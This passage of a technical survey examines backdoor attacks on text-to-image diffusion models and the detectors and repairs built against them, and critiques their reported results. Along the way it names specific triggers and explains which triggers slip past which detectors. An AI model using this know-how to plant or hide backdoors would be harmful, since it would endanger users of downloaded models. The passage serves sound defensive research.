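SET's test results look strong, with an AUROC of at least 0.996 on Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion and BadT2I, 0.929 on IBA and 0.834 on EvilEdit. On IBA, DAA-S reached 0.783 and NaviT2I 0.549 in the same test. But SET's accuracy was about 65 percent on both IBA and EvilEdit, so its learned radius was badly placed for those attacks. In the EvilEdit test, all the triggered prompts also mentioned cats, while the clean ones were random captions, so part of the measured difference may come from the prompts'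 subject rather than the trigger.

A more serious problem appears when the settings change. The table shows SET's average AUROC when Li and colleagues varied one setting and kept the others fixed.

| Clean training prompts | AUROC | Denoising step setting | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.378 | 1 | 0.143 |
| 800 | 0.618 | 3 | 0.420 |
| 1,000 (default) | 0.951 | First five (default) | 0.951 |
| 1,200 | 0.445 | 7 | 0.683 |
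| 1,500 | 0.701 | 9 | 0.308 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that SET tends to rate triggered prompts as more normal than clean ones. Li and colleagues suggest that extra clean prompts can enlarge the region that SET treats as normal. But a larger radius alone wouldn't change the AUROC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the prompts, and it doesn't explain why the score rises again at 1,500 prompts. The training of the small network may be unstable. A defender with only clean prompts couldn't tell that 1,000 works and 1,200 doesn't, so the default result is weak evidence of how SET would perform on an unfamiliar model.

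### Jumps between neighboring noise predictions

The gray-box method in *Backdoor Sentinel* uses less information. Wang and colleagues compare the noise that the denoiser predicts at one step with its prediction at the next:

$$\text{TNC}_t = \text{MSE}(\hat\varepsilon_t,\hat\varepsilon_{t-1})$$

Temporal noise consistency (TNC) refers to how the model's noise predictions change between neighboring denoising steps. The change is fairly predictable for clean prompts but jumps at certain steps for triggered ones, presumably because the backdoor is altering the image the model would normally produce.

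The detector, TNC-Detect, checks about the first 30 of 50 denoising steps and flags the prompt if any of them exceeds its limit. So many checks make false alarms likely. If the steps were independent and the values normally distributed, a limit of 2.5 standard deviations would flag about 17 percent of clean prompts, and a limit of 3 would flag about 4 percent. A uniformly high limit would miss weaker jumps. Wang and colleagues therefore vary it:

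$$\tau_t=\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t,\qquad k_t=2.5+3.5\,\frac{\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_t}{\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_{\min}}$$

The mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ come from 500 clean prompts, and $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest standard deviations in the checked window. The limit is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean where clean prompts vary most and 6 where they vary least.

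TNC-Detect reached an AUROC of 0.967 on BadT2I's one-character trigger, 0.958 on its sentence trigger and 1.000 on VillanDiffusion. It scored 0.804 on EvilEdit and 0.813 on the DreamBooth backdoor that NaviT2I mostly missed. Checking many steps evidently helps when a backdoor acts late. TNC-Detect also handles the sentence trigger better than NaviT2I does, because it doesn't have to break the trigger apart.

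Results on newer models were mixed. On Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger successor, the AUROC for EvilEdit fell to 0.653, while the two BadT2I backdoors stayed above 0.91. Stable Diffusion 3 doesn't predict noise in the same way, so the researchers measured changes in the noisy image instead. They tested only BadT2I on this model, and the AUROC was 0.830 for the one-character trigger and 0.921 for the sentence trigger.

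### Learning the normal course of denoising

Each of these detectors depends on one kind of anomaly, which a new attack may not produce. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) introduced Normal Diffusion Dynamics Learning (NDDL), which instead models how generation normally proceeds.

At each step, NDDL summarizes three things: the attention weights, the noisy latent image and the predicted noise. There are four kinds of measurement for each, such as how concentrated the attention is, how sharply the path of the latent image bends, and how much of the noise lies in fine detail. Together they form a list of numbers $r_t$. A small network $G_\theta$, trained only on clean prompts, predicts how the list will change by the next step, and the detector measures its error:

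$$E_t=\frac1d\,\big\lVert r_{t+1}-\big(r_t+G_\theta(r_t,t)\big)\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $d$ is the length of the list. NDDL averages the error over windows of five steps and uses the highest average as the prompt's score. Averaging over the whole generation would dilute a short disturbance, and the error at a single step proved too unreliable.

Suppose the network's prediction of a normal step is off by at most $\eta$, and the backdoor shifts the step by $\delta$. Then the error is at most $\eta$ for a clean prompt and at least $\lVert\delta\rVert-\eta$ for a triggered one, so the two can't overlap if $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is more than twice $\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$, for example, a shift of 0.25 is always detectable, while a shift of 0.15 may not be. The argument also assumes that the training prompts cover everything normal, because a harmless but unusual prompt could have a large error too.

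On Stable Diffusion 1.5, NDDL's AUROC was 0.992 on BadT2I, 0.986 on EvilEdit and 0.981 on Rickrolling. It was 0.983 on MasqLoRA, which hides a backdoor in an adapter, and 0.970 on STEBA, the attack from *STEDiff*. The best competing detector scored 0.896 on STEBA. NDDL's EvilEdit score is far higher than any the other methods achieved in their own papers, but T2IShield also reached 0.858 on EvilEdit in this test, so the test was probably easier than theirs.

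NDDL could not reliably detect BadT2I from any single source of information. Its AUROC was 0.62 with attention alone, 0.60 with the latent image alone and 0.63 with the noise alone, but 0.99 with all three. The low score for noise is hard to reconcile with TNC-Detect, which reached 0.967 on the same attack from noise predictions alone. NDDL's short summary of the noise may discard the detail that TNC-Detect relies on.

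The two lines of work also differ in timing. DAA and NaviT2I get their clearest signals from the first few steps, while NDDL did best between steps 16 and 30 and worst before that. The methods may be measuring different effects of the trigger. An unusual word can change the network's activity at once, but the image may take several steps to start developing abnormally.

Li and colleagues also tested newer models and report that NDDL outperformed the other detectors on SDXL. Stable Diffusion 3.5 replaces the U-Net with a transformer, so T2IShield, which needs the U-Net's attention maps, can't run on it without changes. On a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a Rickrolling backdoor, NDDL had an AUROC of 0.927 and NaviT2I had 0.825. One attack is too few to show that NDDL works on this type of model in general.

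### Finding the trigger word

After flagging a prompt, a defender will usually want to know which word is responsible. T2IShield finds it by repeated halving. The program generates an image from the first half of the prompt and compares it with the image from the full prompt. If the two are similar enough, the trigger must be in that half. Otherwise the program tries the second half. It then splits the matching half and repeats the test until one token remains.

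For example, the prompt "A photo of a smiling latte man outdoors" has eight words, each assumed to be one token, and "latte" is the trigger. The program already has the image from the full prompt.

| Part of the prompt | Backdoor target appears? | New images so far |
|---|---|---|
| A photo of a | No | 1 |
| smiling latte man outdoors | Yes | 2 |
| smiling latte | Yes | 3 |
| smiling | No | 4 |
| latte | Yes | 5 |

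An eight-word prompt takes three rounds. Each round generates one new image if the trigger is in the first half and two if it is in the second, so the total is three images when the trigger is the first word, six when it is the last, and 4.5 on average. The program could skip the second image and assume the trigger is in the second half, but it generates the image as a check. If neither half reproduces the picture, the program dismisses the prompt as a false alarm.

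Wang and colleagues tested the search on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean prompts. They used CLIP to compare the images and counted a similarity above 0.85 as a match, which gave an F1 score of 86 percent. The search took 39 seconds per prompt on a consumer graphics card, compared with 14 seconds to generate one image.

The search depends on a different form of assimilation, in which the trigger produces the same picture whatever text surrounds it. This holds when the backdoor produces a fixed image, but not when it replaces one object in the scene. The search can also miss a trigger that is a phrase, because splitting the prompt can break the phrase apart. The first split of "I saw a beautiful cat on the sofa" falls between "beautiful" and "cat", so neither half contains EvilEdit's full trigger and the program would detect nothing wrong.

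NDDL replaces words and leaves the rest of the prompt in place. For each position $i$, it tries several bland words $v$ and calculates how far the suspicion score $S$ falls:

$$C_i=S(p)-\operatorname{median}_{v}\,S\big(p^{(i\to v)}\big)$$

The program first tests the bland words on clean prompts and keeps only those that barely change the score. It then uses several and takes the median, in case one interacts with the backdoor. If the trigger is "beautiful cat", replacing either word should disable it, so both words stand out.

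The next table shows how often each method identified every word or character of the trigger correctly, in tests by Li and colleagues.

| Trigger | T2IShield | NaviT2I | NDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 86.8% | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Several tokens | 81.3% | 96.8% | 98.5% |
| Special character | 89.2% | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| Sentence | 73.8% | 81.5% | 89.2% |

NDDL's gain over NaviT2I is small except for sentence triggers, where NDDL still misses part of the trigger in about one prompt in nine. T2IShield's results for longer triggers are surprisingly good, given that plain halving down to one token can't return a whole sentence. Li and colleagues presumably adapted the search. NDDL's accuracy also takes more computation. With five bland words, an eight-word prompt would need 40 partial generations, compared with at most six images for halving.

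### What a verdict costs

Zhai and colleagues measured 7.4 seconds per prompt for T2IShield and 1.2 seconds for NaviT2I on the same graphics card. T2IShield needs all 50 denoising steps. NaviT2I runs only the first step, once for the full prompt and once for each masked word, which is about seven times for a typical MS-COCO caption. In a separate test on a faster card, T2IShield took 3.2 seconds, DAA-I 0.32 and DAA-S 0.41.

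For a clean prompt, T2IShield's norm test adds only about 9 milliseconds, because the rest of its listed time is spent generating an image that the service has to generate anyway. NaviT2I's masked runs, however, are extra work. The next table separates image generation from the work that detection adds. The counts for SET, TNC-Detect and NDDL follow from their settings, assuming that NDDL stops after the middle steps.

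| Detector | Denoiser runs before clearing a prompt | Runs that don't contribute to the image | Examples used to set it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | 50 | 0 | 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts |
| DAA | 5 or 6 | 0 | Clean and triggered prompts from five attacks |
| NaviT2I | About 7 | About 6 | Clean prompts |
| SET | About 30 | About 25 | 1,000 clean prompts |
| TNC-Detect | About 30 | 0 | 500 clean prompts |
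| NDDL | About 30 | 0 | Clean prompts |

*Backdoor Sentinel* reports a lower figure of 8.3 steps per prompt for TNC-Detect. That is plausible for triggered prompts, because the program can stop at the first jump, but it has to check the whole window before it can classify a prompt as clean.

DAA requires the least computation, but it needs triggered examples, and someone who has just downloaded a suspicious model won't have any from that model. They could plant backdoors in a clean model and use examples from that instead. But IBA's results against T2IShield show that a threshold that works for known attacks can be useless against a new one, even when the underlying signal still separates triggered prompts from clean ones.

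Setting a threshold from clean prompts avoids this problem, but the defender still has to decide how many false alarms to accept. NaviT2I flags scores more than 1.2 standard deviations above the clean average. If clean scores follow a normal distribution, as the method assumes, it would flag about 11.5 percent of clean prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, that is roughly 1,150 false alarms for each triggered prompt. Raising the threshold to 3 standard deviations would reduce that to about 13 but would miss more triggers, and EvilEdit's would probably be among the first missed. T2IShield's halving search could recheck the flagged prompts and release most of the clean ones, but it would tend to release those with EvilEdit's triggers as well.

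## Detecting or disabling triggers without access to the weights

A customer with black-box access to an online image service can only send inputs and look at the pictures that come back. Some defenses vary an input slightly and compare the resulting pictures to decide whether the original input contained a trigger. Others rewrite every prompt before it reaches the model to try to disable any trigger it contains.

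### Checking whether the pictures stay alike

*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a detector for both noise and prompt triggers. It generates several pictures from slightly changed versions of the input. A clean input should lead to varied pictures, while one with a trigger should keep producing the backdoor target. DisDet's histogram test doesn't need the weights either, but it checks only the starting noise.

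To test a noise sample, the program makes four altered copies by adding fresh noise at a weight of 0.01. To test a prompt, it appends a random phrase, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer", because it can't add Gaussian noise to text. If the prompt contains VillanDiffusion's trigger "mignneko", all the versions should still produce the attacker's picture.

CLIP then turns each picture into a vector $z_i$. UFID treats the pictures as points in a graph, joins every pair with a line weighted by their cosine similarity, and calculates the graph's density:

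$$DS=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\cos(z_i,z_j)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pictures. The table works through an invented example with four pictures, which form six pairs.

| Pair | Triggered prompt | Clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Sum | 5.64 | 4.08 |
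| Density (sum divided by 12) | 0.47 | 0.34 |

The average similarity is 0.94 for the triggered prompt and 0.68 for the clean one, and the density is half that average. To set the threshold, the defender generates one picture from each of 20 clean inputs, averages each picture's similarity to the other 19, and takes the highest average. This calculation doesn't halve the averages, so the software presumably uses the full average for the density too. Otherwise even identical pictures would score only 0.5 and might pass as clean.

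Guan and colleagues support the method with a theorem, but it assumes most of its conclusion. Its premise is that clean pictures already vary more than triggered ones by a certain margin. By their own lemma, the added noise then halves the variance of both groups, which narrows the gap. The proof also assumes the added noise is as strong as the original, while UFID adds it at a weight of 0.01.

Such a small change may do little by itself to make clean pictures differ. The noise-trigger tests used DDPM models, whose usual sampler adds fresh noise at every step, so clean pictures would differ even if the starting noise were identical. With a deterministic sampler, five nearly identical clean inputs might produce five nearly identical pictures, and UFID would wrongly flag them.

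In those tests, UFID had an AUROC between 0.96 and 1.00 against BadDiffusion and TrojDiff. Its precision and detection rates imply that it flagged 3 to 10 percent of clean noise samples. TERD, which needs the weights, made no errors in the same comparison. Prompt triggers were harder to detect, as the results on captioned faces show. The false alarm rates assume equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts.

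| Backdoor | AUROC | Detection rate | Implied false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, fixed image | 0.96 | 95% | 8% |
| Rickrolling, whole prompt | 0.90 | 84% | 13% |
| Rickrolling, style only | 0.87 | 81% | 18% |
| Personalization, one object | 0.82 | 72% | 23% |

On captioned Pokémon pictures, the AUROC also stayed above 0.8 for every attack, but this depended on the image encoder. When Guan and colleagues replaced CLIP with a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the AUROC on the Pokémon pictures fell from 0.94 to 0.64 for VillanDiffusion and from 0.91 to 0.66 for Rickrolling.

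Each check requires generating five pictures instead of one, which takes about five times the computation. Guan and colleagues consider the delay acceptable. Generating the pictures in parallel shortens it, but a customer who pays per picture would still pay for all five.

### Why similarity misses smaller changes

UFID's test has the same weakness as Elijah's image comparison. When a backdoor swaps one object or changes the style, the rest of the picture still varies with the prompt.

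Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BlackMirror*, measured the average similarity that UFID relies on.

| Backdoor | Clean prompts | Triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, fixed image | 0.817 | 0.945 |
| Rickrolling, whole prompt | 0.799 | 0.931 |
| BadT2I, dog becomes cat | 0.748 | 0.757 |
| BadT2I, patch | 0.748 | 0.767 |
| BadT2I, black and white | 0.748 | 0.764 |
| Rickrolling, black and white | 0.799 | 0.806 |

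The gap is about 0.13 when the backdoor replaces the whole picture and at most 0.02 otherwise. Normal scores also vary between models. Clean prompts scored higher in the VillanDiffusion model than triggered prompts did in the BadT2I model, so a defender can't reuse one model's threshold for another.

Guan and colleagues acknowledge that UFID alone can't reliably detect BadT2I's object swaps. They suggest adding a CLIP measure of how well the picture matches the prompt, and report that the combined score reached an AUROC of 0.94 for object swaps, 0.90 for patches and 0.86 for styles.

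BlackMirror's measurements make these figures look optimistic. When BadT2I turned a dog into a cat, the average CLIP match fell only from 0.321 to 0.305, and backdoors that added a patch or changed the style affected it even less. Guan and colleagues' object test turned motorbikes into bikes. On the same kind of swap, a detector that used only the CLIP match caught 16 percent of triggered prompts. Adding UFID's similarity score could help little, since it barely changes for these backdoors.

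### Comparing the objects in the prompt and the picture

BlackMirror looks for specific mismatches between the prompt and the image instead of computing an overall score. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, and a vision-language model lists the objects in the image. BlackMirror makes the second list several times and keeps the objects that appear in at least half of the versions.

Suppose a prompt asks for a dog under an umbrella and contains BadT2I's invisible trigger. The picture shows a cat, an umbrella and a tree. The umbrella is in both the prompt and the picture, so the program treats it as safe. It treats the dog as suspicious because it is missing from the picture, and the cat and the tree as suspicious because the prompt didn't mention them.

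Ordinary pictures also contain things nobody requested. The program therefore removes randomly chosen safe objects from the prompt, here the umbrella, and generates five new pictures. For each one, it gives the vision-language model a question such as "Does this image contain a cat?" and reads off the probability $p_i$ of a yes. The scores for an unexpected and a missing object are

$$s_{\text{new}}=\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}p_i,\qquad s_{\text{lost}}=\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}(1-p_i)$$

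The program flags the prompt if any object scores above 0.999. A tree that appears in two of the five pictures scores about 0.4, which is too low to flag the prompt. A cat that is plainly visible in all five can score above the threshold. Separate checks look for a patch that seems pasted in and for an artistic style that isn't specified in the prompt.

Without the persistence check, the false alarm rate averaged 93 percent. The next table compares the full method with UFID on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each cell gives the detection rate followed by the false alarm rate, both in percent.

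| Backdoor | UFID | BlackMirror |
|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one object | 76 / 52 | 90 / 14 |
| EvilEdit, one object | 67 / 38 | 86 / 10 |
| Personalization, one object | 74 / 52 | 96 / 0 |
| Rickrolling, dog becomes cat | 100 / 60 | 100 / 4 |
| VillanDiffusion, fixed image | 83 / 0 | 100 / 28 |
| BadT2I, patch | 84 / 60 | 96 / 16 |
| Rickrolling, style | 65 / 68 | 100 / 20 |
| BadT2I, style | 88 / 60 | 96 / 28 |
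| Average | 80 / 49 | 95 / 15 |

BlackMirror's average F1 score was 89 percent, compared with 72 percent for UFID. On Rickrolling's style backdoor, UFID flagged clean prompts slightly more often than triggered ones. UFID outperformed BlackMirror only on the backdoor that produces a fixed image, where its assumption about similarity holds.

These results are less precise than they look. Li and colleagues generated 200 prompts per backdoor, but the reported percentages are consistent with tests of about 50, so a single picture can change a rate by 4 points or more. The paper's text gives false alarm rates below 5 percent for object swaps, but its table gives 14 percent for BadT2I and 10 percent for EvilEdit. A 15 percent false alarm rate would block about one clean prompt in seven.

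The method is also sensitive to its threshold. Lowering it from 0.999 to 0.99 doubled the false alarm rate for BadT2I's object swap to 28 percent, and raising it to 0.9999 cut the detection rate from 90 to 50 percent. A defender with only clean prompts could measure the false alarm rate but not the detection rate.

Li and colleagues list their method's reliance on a vision-language model as a limitation. They also used one to decide which test pictures showed the backdoor target. If both models miss the same object, the detector misses the backdoor and the test counts the picture as clean, so the published detection rates may be too high. The rest of the method does contribute to detection, because using the vision-language model directly as a detector gave an average F1 score of only 69 percent.

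Backdoors that swap one object for a closely related one are also harder to detect. When BadT2I turned motorbikes into bikes, BlackMirror caught only 52 percent of triggered prompts. Under its instructions, two objects count as the same if one is a typical example of the other, which probably hid some of these swaps.

BlackMirror also assumes that safe objects are unrelated to the trigger. This assumption fails for a backdoor that adds a McDonald's logo whenever the prompt mentions a "delicious burger". Because the model draws the burger correctly, BlackMirror may remove the burger from the prompt. That would also remove the trigger, so the logo would disappear, and BlackMirror could mistake the logo for a random addition.

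BlackMirror took 25.5 seconds per prompt on two consumer graphics cards, compared with 24.0 for UFID. Generating the extra pictures accounts for most of the time in both cases.

### Editing every prompt

A service can avoid the extra pictures by treating every prompt as suspicious. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, tried disturbing the text before it reaches the model. Their program can make four kinds of edit:

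- It replaces look-alike characters from other alphabets with Latin ones.
- It swaps words for synonyms.
- It translates some words, so that "white cat" becomes "white gato".
- It adds, deletes or swaps random letters, so that "beautiful car" becomes "beautful car".

These edits cut the attack success rate from 100 percent to 0 for Rickrolling and for a personalization backdoor. For VillanDiffusion, the rate fell from 99 percent to 28 with the trigger "latte coffee" and from 100 percent to 30 with "mignneko". Restoring a Latin "o" is an easy way to stop Rickrolling because it recovers the prompt the user probably meant to type, but it could spoil prompts written in another alphabet.

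Chew and colleagues chose different settings for each attack. Against "latte coffee", for example, they altered every word and dropped the limits meant to preserve the meaning. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tailor the settings this way, and Chew and colleagues left the search for one general setting to later work.

The FID improved in all of these tests, for example from 41 to 31 for Rickrolling. But FID doesn't measure whether images match their prompts, so if a misspelling turned "cat" into "car", a realistic picture of a car might hardly affect the score.

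### Finding different words for the same picture

In a later test by the same group, small edits failed badly against an EvilEdit backdoor with the trigger "mb pen" (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *PEPPER*).

| Defense | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12 |
| Synonym for every word | 100% | 49 |
| Simple paraphrase | 100% | 11 |
| The 2024 mix of edits | 63% | 85 |
| PEPPER | 1% | 38 |

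They attribute this to the backdoor also affecting words close in meaning to the trigger. For example, a model backdoored to draw a zebra for "beautiful cat" also drew one for "pretty neko". In the "mb pen" test, synonym replacement may also have left "mb" unchanged because it isn't an ordinary word.

PEPPER instructs GPT-4.1 to rewrite the prompt with words that differ in meaning but produce a similar picture, so "latte" might become "beige beverage". GPT-4.1 also adds a few harmless details, because many triggers weaken in longer prompts, where more words share the attention weights.

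Chew and colleagues tested short prompts, such as "a photo of" followed by the trigger, and long ones made from ordinary photo captions. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), measured with CLIP.

| Backdoor and trigger | Short, no defense | Short, PEPPER | Long, no defense | Long, PEPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, Armenian letter | 100% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| Personalization, "beautiful car" | 100% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
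| VillanDiffusion, "sks" | 56% | 0% | 43% | 3% |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 97% | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 100% | 32% | 2% | 3% |
| EvilEdit, "mb pen" | 100% | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The long-prompt results for EvilEdit are not evidence that PEPPER works, because the attack had already stopped working without it. In these prompts, the trigger often came at the end of an unrelated caption, such as one about a person lying on a bed, so it had little influence over the scene.

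PEPPER hardly helped against the trigger "latte coffee". One rewritten prompt described a caramel-colored drink made with steamed milk, which still seems close enough to activate a backdoor that responds to many related phrases. Rewriting is even less likely to help when the trigger is a meaning rather than a phrase, because paraphrases also activate the backdoor, as in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

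UFID can close part of this gap, because "latte coffee" replaces the whole picture. When Chew and colleagues ran UFID on the rewritten prompts, the ASR for this trigger fell to 0 percent on short prompts and 9 percent on long ones. They report that the combination reduced the ASR to zero for every short-prompt attack, but this holds only when the pictures are evaluated with GPT-4o. When they are evaluated with CLIP, "beautiful cat" still succeeded 30 percent of the time.

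PEPPER needs only one call to a language model and no extra images. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, gave results similar to GPT-4.1's, so a service could run the defense on its own hardware.

However, users lose some control over the picture. In the Rickrolling test, PEPPER raised the FID from 13 to 27 for short prompts and from 23 to 32 for long ones. Chew and colleagues attribute this mostly to small changes in style. Their examples suggest larger changes too, since a stone tower became a granite pillar and a beautiful car became a "metallic chariot". For "a photo of sks", GPT-4.1 described a set of rifles, apparently because the SKS is a rifle.

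They did not measure how well the pictures matched the original prompts, so the size of this loss is unknown. The rewriting could also break legitimate personalization. If a user has taught the model a made-up word for their own dog, a program that replaces or drops unfamiliar words will remove the dog from the picture.

### Damage that remains without the trigger

Removing the trigger doesn't always restore normal behavior. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, studied a Rickrolling backdoor that made pictures black and white when the prompt contained a trigger letter. When a prompt without that letter asked for a black-and-white photo of a cat, the model produced a color image. The backdoor had damaged how the text encoder handled the black-and-white style.

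They measured the damage by giving the same prompt $x$ to the clean and backdoored encoders and comparing the resulting vectors:

$$\text{SDS}(x)=1-\cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),f_{\text{bd}}(x)\big)$$

A score of 0 means the vectors point in the same direction. Chen and Zhu compared 120 prompts related to each backdoor target with 120 unrelated ones, all without triggers. The average score for related prompts was 9.4 times as high as for unrelated ones when the target was black and white, 3.2 times when it was a blurry style and 1.5 times when it was a dog.

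Chen and Zhu think this happens because training pulls triggered prompts toward the target but is also meant to leave clean prompts unchanged. The target moves little, but the area around it has to stretch. Standard quality checks can miss this because very few of their test prompts specify the affected style.

Style backdoors had the clearest effect on the pictures. The black-and-white backdoor significantly reduced the match between related prompts and their pictures, by as much as a third in the worst cases. The dog backdoor caused no significant change overall, and a personalization backdoor that altered only one word's vector also did little damage. Chen and Zhu did not study backdoors in the denoiser.

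This damage surrounds the backdoor target, while Chew and colleagues' "pretty neko" example concerns words close to the trigger. Small edits can fail in both cases. A synonym for the trigger may still activate the backdoor. A prompt near the target may contain no trigger to remove, and changing "black and white" to "grayscale" keeps it in the damaged area. A rewrite that moved the prompt out of that area would probably also drop the style the user wanted, so someone with access to the weights has to repair the encoder.

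## Removing a noise-triggered backdoor: experiments with fine-tuning and pruning

Someone who finds a backdoor in a downloaded model can delete it or try to remove the backdoor while keeping what the model has learned. The obvious repair is to continue training on clean images. An and colleagues tried this on three BadDiffusion models with 10 percent of the clean training data, and the attack success rate (ASR) stayed close to 100 percent.

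### Why clean images leave the backdoor in place

Chou and colleagues trained BadDiffusion with one loss for clean examples and another, which contains the trigger, for poisoned ones. Fine-tuning on clean images uses only the first loss, which doesn't measure how the network responds to triggered noise. The backdoored model also already does well on clean examples, so fine-tuning changes its weights little.

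Clean inputs also almost never resemble triggered ones by chance. With the scattered trigger from the noise-screening example, a clean sample has roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of getting even halfway to the triggered ones. Nothing in the clean-training loss favors weakening the backdoor, though this can still happen by accident because the network uses the same weights for both kinds of input.

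Other kinds of model show a similar pattern. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning weakens a text-to-image backdoor only gradually, and that training small adapters weakens it less than full fine-tuning does. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), clean fine-tuning left the attack success rate above 83 percent for five of six attacks on one model that describes images in words.

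### Retraining the response to the trigger

Elijah's repair uses $\tau$, the trigger that its search recovered. The simplest approach, training the network until its output is the same with and without $\tau$, could ruin the model's ordinary images. In the earlier one-pixel example, the backdoored network's average output is 1 with the trigger and 0 without it. Training could make the two equal by raising the output without the trigger to 1 instead of lowering the output with the trigger to 0.

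An and colleagues avoid this by making a frozen copy of the model, $\varepsilon_f$, before the repair starts. They then minimize the sum of three terms:

$$\underbrace{\lVert \varepsilon_\theta(\varepsilon+\tau,T)-\varepsilon_f(\varepsilon,T)\rVert}_{\text{removal}}+\underbrace{\lVert \varepsilon_\theta(\varepsilon,T)-\varepsilon_f(\varepsilon,T)\rVert}_{\text{preservation}}+\underbrace{\lVert \varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2}_{\text{ordinary training}}$$

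The removal term compares the network's output on triggered noise with the frozen copy's output on the same noise without the trigger. In the one-pixel example, this term starts at 1 and reaches 0 only when the triggered output is 0. The preservation term keeps the network's output on clean noise the same. Both terms apply only at step $T$, so they need no images. The last term is the usual diffusion training loss, which covers all the steps and needs images.

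An and colleagues first tried the repair without the ordinary training loss. Within 20 updates, the attacker's trigger no longer produced the target image, a hat. But when they ran their trigger search again on the repaired model, they found a different pattern that still produced the hat, so the repair had disabled the original trigger without removing the backdoor.

This is less surprising given that a backdoor responds to a range of patterns besides its real trigger. An and colleagues found that recovered triggers usually look different from the real ones but still work. The removal term trains the network on only one of these patterns, at one step. The network's behavior at the later steps, which draw most of the hat, may change very little.

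Longer training could remove what remained of the backdoor, but it could also degrade the model's ordinary images. An and colleagues added the ordinary training loss to prevent this damage. On the models where plain fine-tuning had failed, training with all three loss terms reduced the ASR to zero within five passes over the data.

### Elijah's results

The table shows the relative change in each score after the full repair. Large drops in ASR and in similarity to the target image (SSIM) are good, while a rise in FID means ordinary images got worse.

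| Attack and model | ASR | SSIM | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | −100% | −99% | 0% |
| BadDiffusion, CelebA-HQ | −100% | −100% | +10% |
| TrojDiff, CIFAR-10, DDPM sampler | −100% | −96% | +4% |
| TrojDiff, CIFAR-10, DDIM sampler | −100% | −96% | +3% |
| VillanDiffusion, score-based model (NCSN) | −96% | −90% | +17% |
| VillanDiffusion, latent diffusion model | −100% | −99% | −31% |
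| VillanDiffusion, CIFAR-10, deterministic samplers | −100% | −100% | +17% |
| Average | −99% | −97% | +3% |

The repair was weakest on the score-based model, where about 4 percent of the original success rate remained. An and colleagues suggest that score-based models and models with deterministic samplers are more sensitive to training on a small dataset, which would explain the larger loss of image quality.

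The average FID change of 3 percent understates the usual damage from the repair because it includes the latent diffusion model, whose FID improved by 31 percent. Without that model, FID rose by about 9 percent on average. An and colleagues calculated each FID from only 2,048 images because generating more for hundreds of models would have taken too long, so the smaller changes may be partly noise.

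Trigger size and poisoning rate made little difference to Elijah's removal of backdoors. It removed them at every size and rate on which An and colleagues had tested its detection. The FID rose by at most 11 percent in the trigger-size test and 20 percent in the poisoning-rate test.

TrojDiff already trains the network to output plain noise on triggered inputs, so the removal term in the loss should have little to correct. An and colleagues nevertheless report complete removal, but when *BackdoorDM* (2025) reran the repair, it changed TrojDiff's triggered images much less than BadDiffusion's.

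### Repairing a model with its own images

For the ordinary training loss, An and colleagues also tried replacing the real clean training images with the same number of images that the backdoored model had generated from clean noise. The ASR and SSIM curves for the two versions overlapped, and the FID changed similarly.

A defender can repair the model by training it on images it generates, because the attacker has to keep its ordinary images good or nobody would use it. This doesn't work for a classifier, which produces labels instead of images. However, the generated images are imperfect copies of the original data, so the repaired model also learns from any flaws in them.

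### Cutting out the channels that serve the backdoor

Diff-Cleanse, by Jiang and colleagues, removes parts of the network instead of retraining its response. Each layer of a U-Net consists of many channels, groups of weights that each compute one feature of the image. The method searches for channels that matter to triggered denoising but not to clean denoising, and deletes them.

Deleting every channel in turn to see what happens would take too long, so the program estimates the effect from the slope of the loss. This is a first-order Taylor approximation. If a weight is 0.2 and the loss rises by 0.5 for each unit of increase in that weight, setting the weight to zero should change the loss by about 0.1. The importance of channel $i$ is the sum of these estimates over its weights:

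$$I_i=\sum_k\left|\theta_{ik}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_{ik}}\right|$$

The program calculates this score once with clean inputs and once with triggered ones. The attacker's target is unknown, so the program makes the triggered inputs from clean images, noise and the recovered trigger. It uses only the noisiest 5 percent of the steps, where the trigger is strongest, although other choices worked about equally well.

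The program then deletes the channels whose triggered score exceeds their clean score by the most. A made-up example with three channels shows how this differs from ordinary pruning.

| Channel | Clean score | Triggered score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Diff-Cleanse would delete channel B. Diff-Pruning, an earlier method for shrinking diffusion models, would delete channel C first because C contributes least to clean images, and the backdoor would remain intact.

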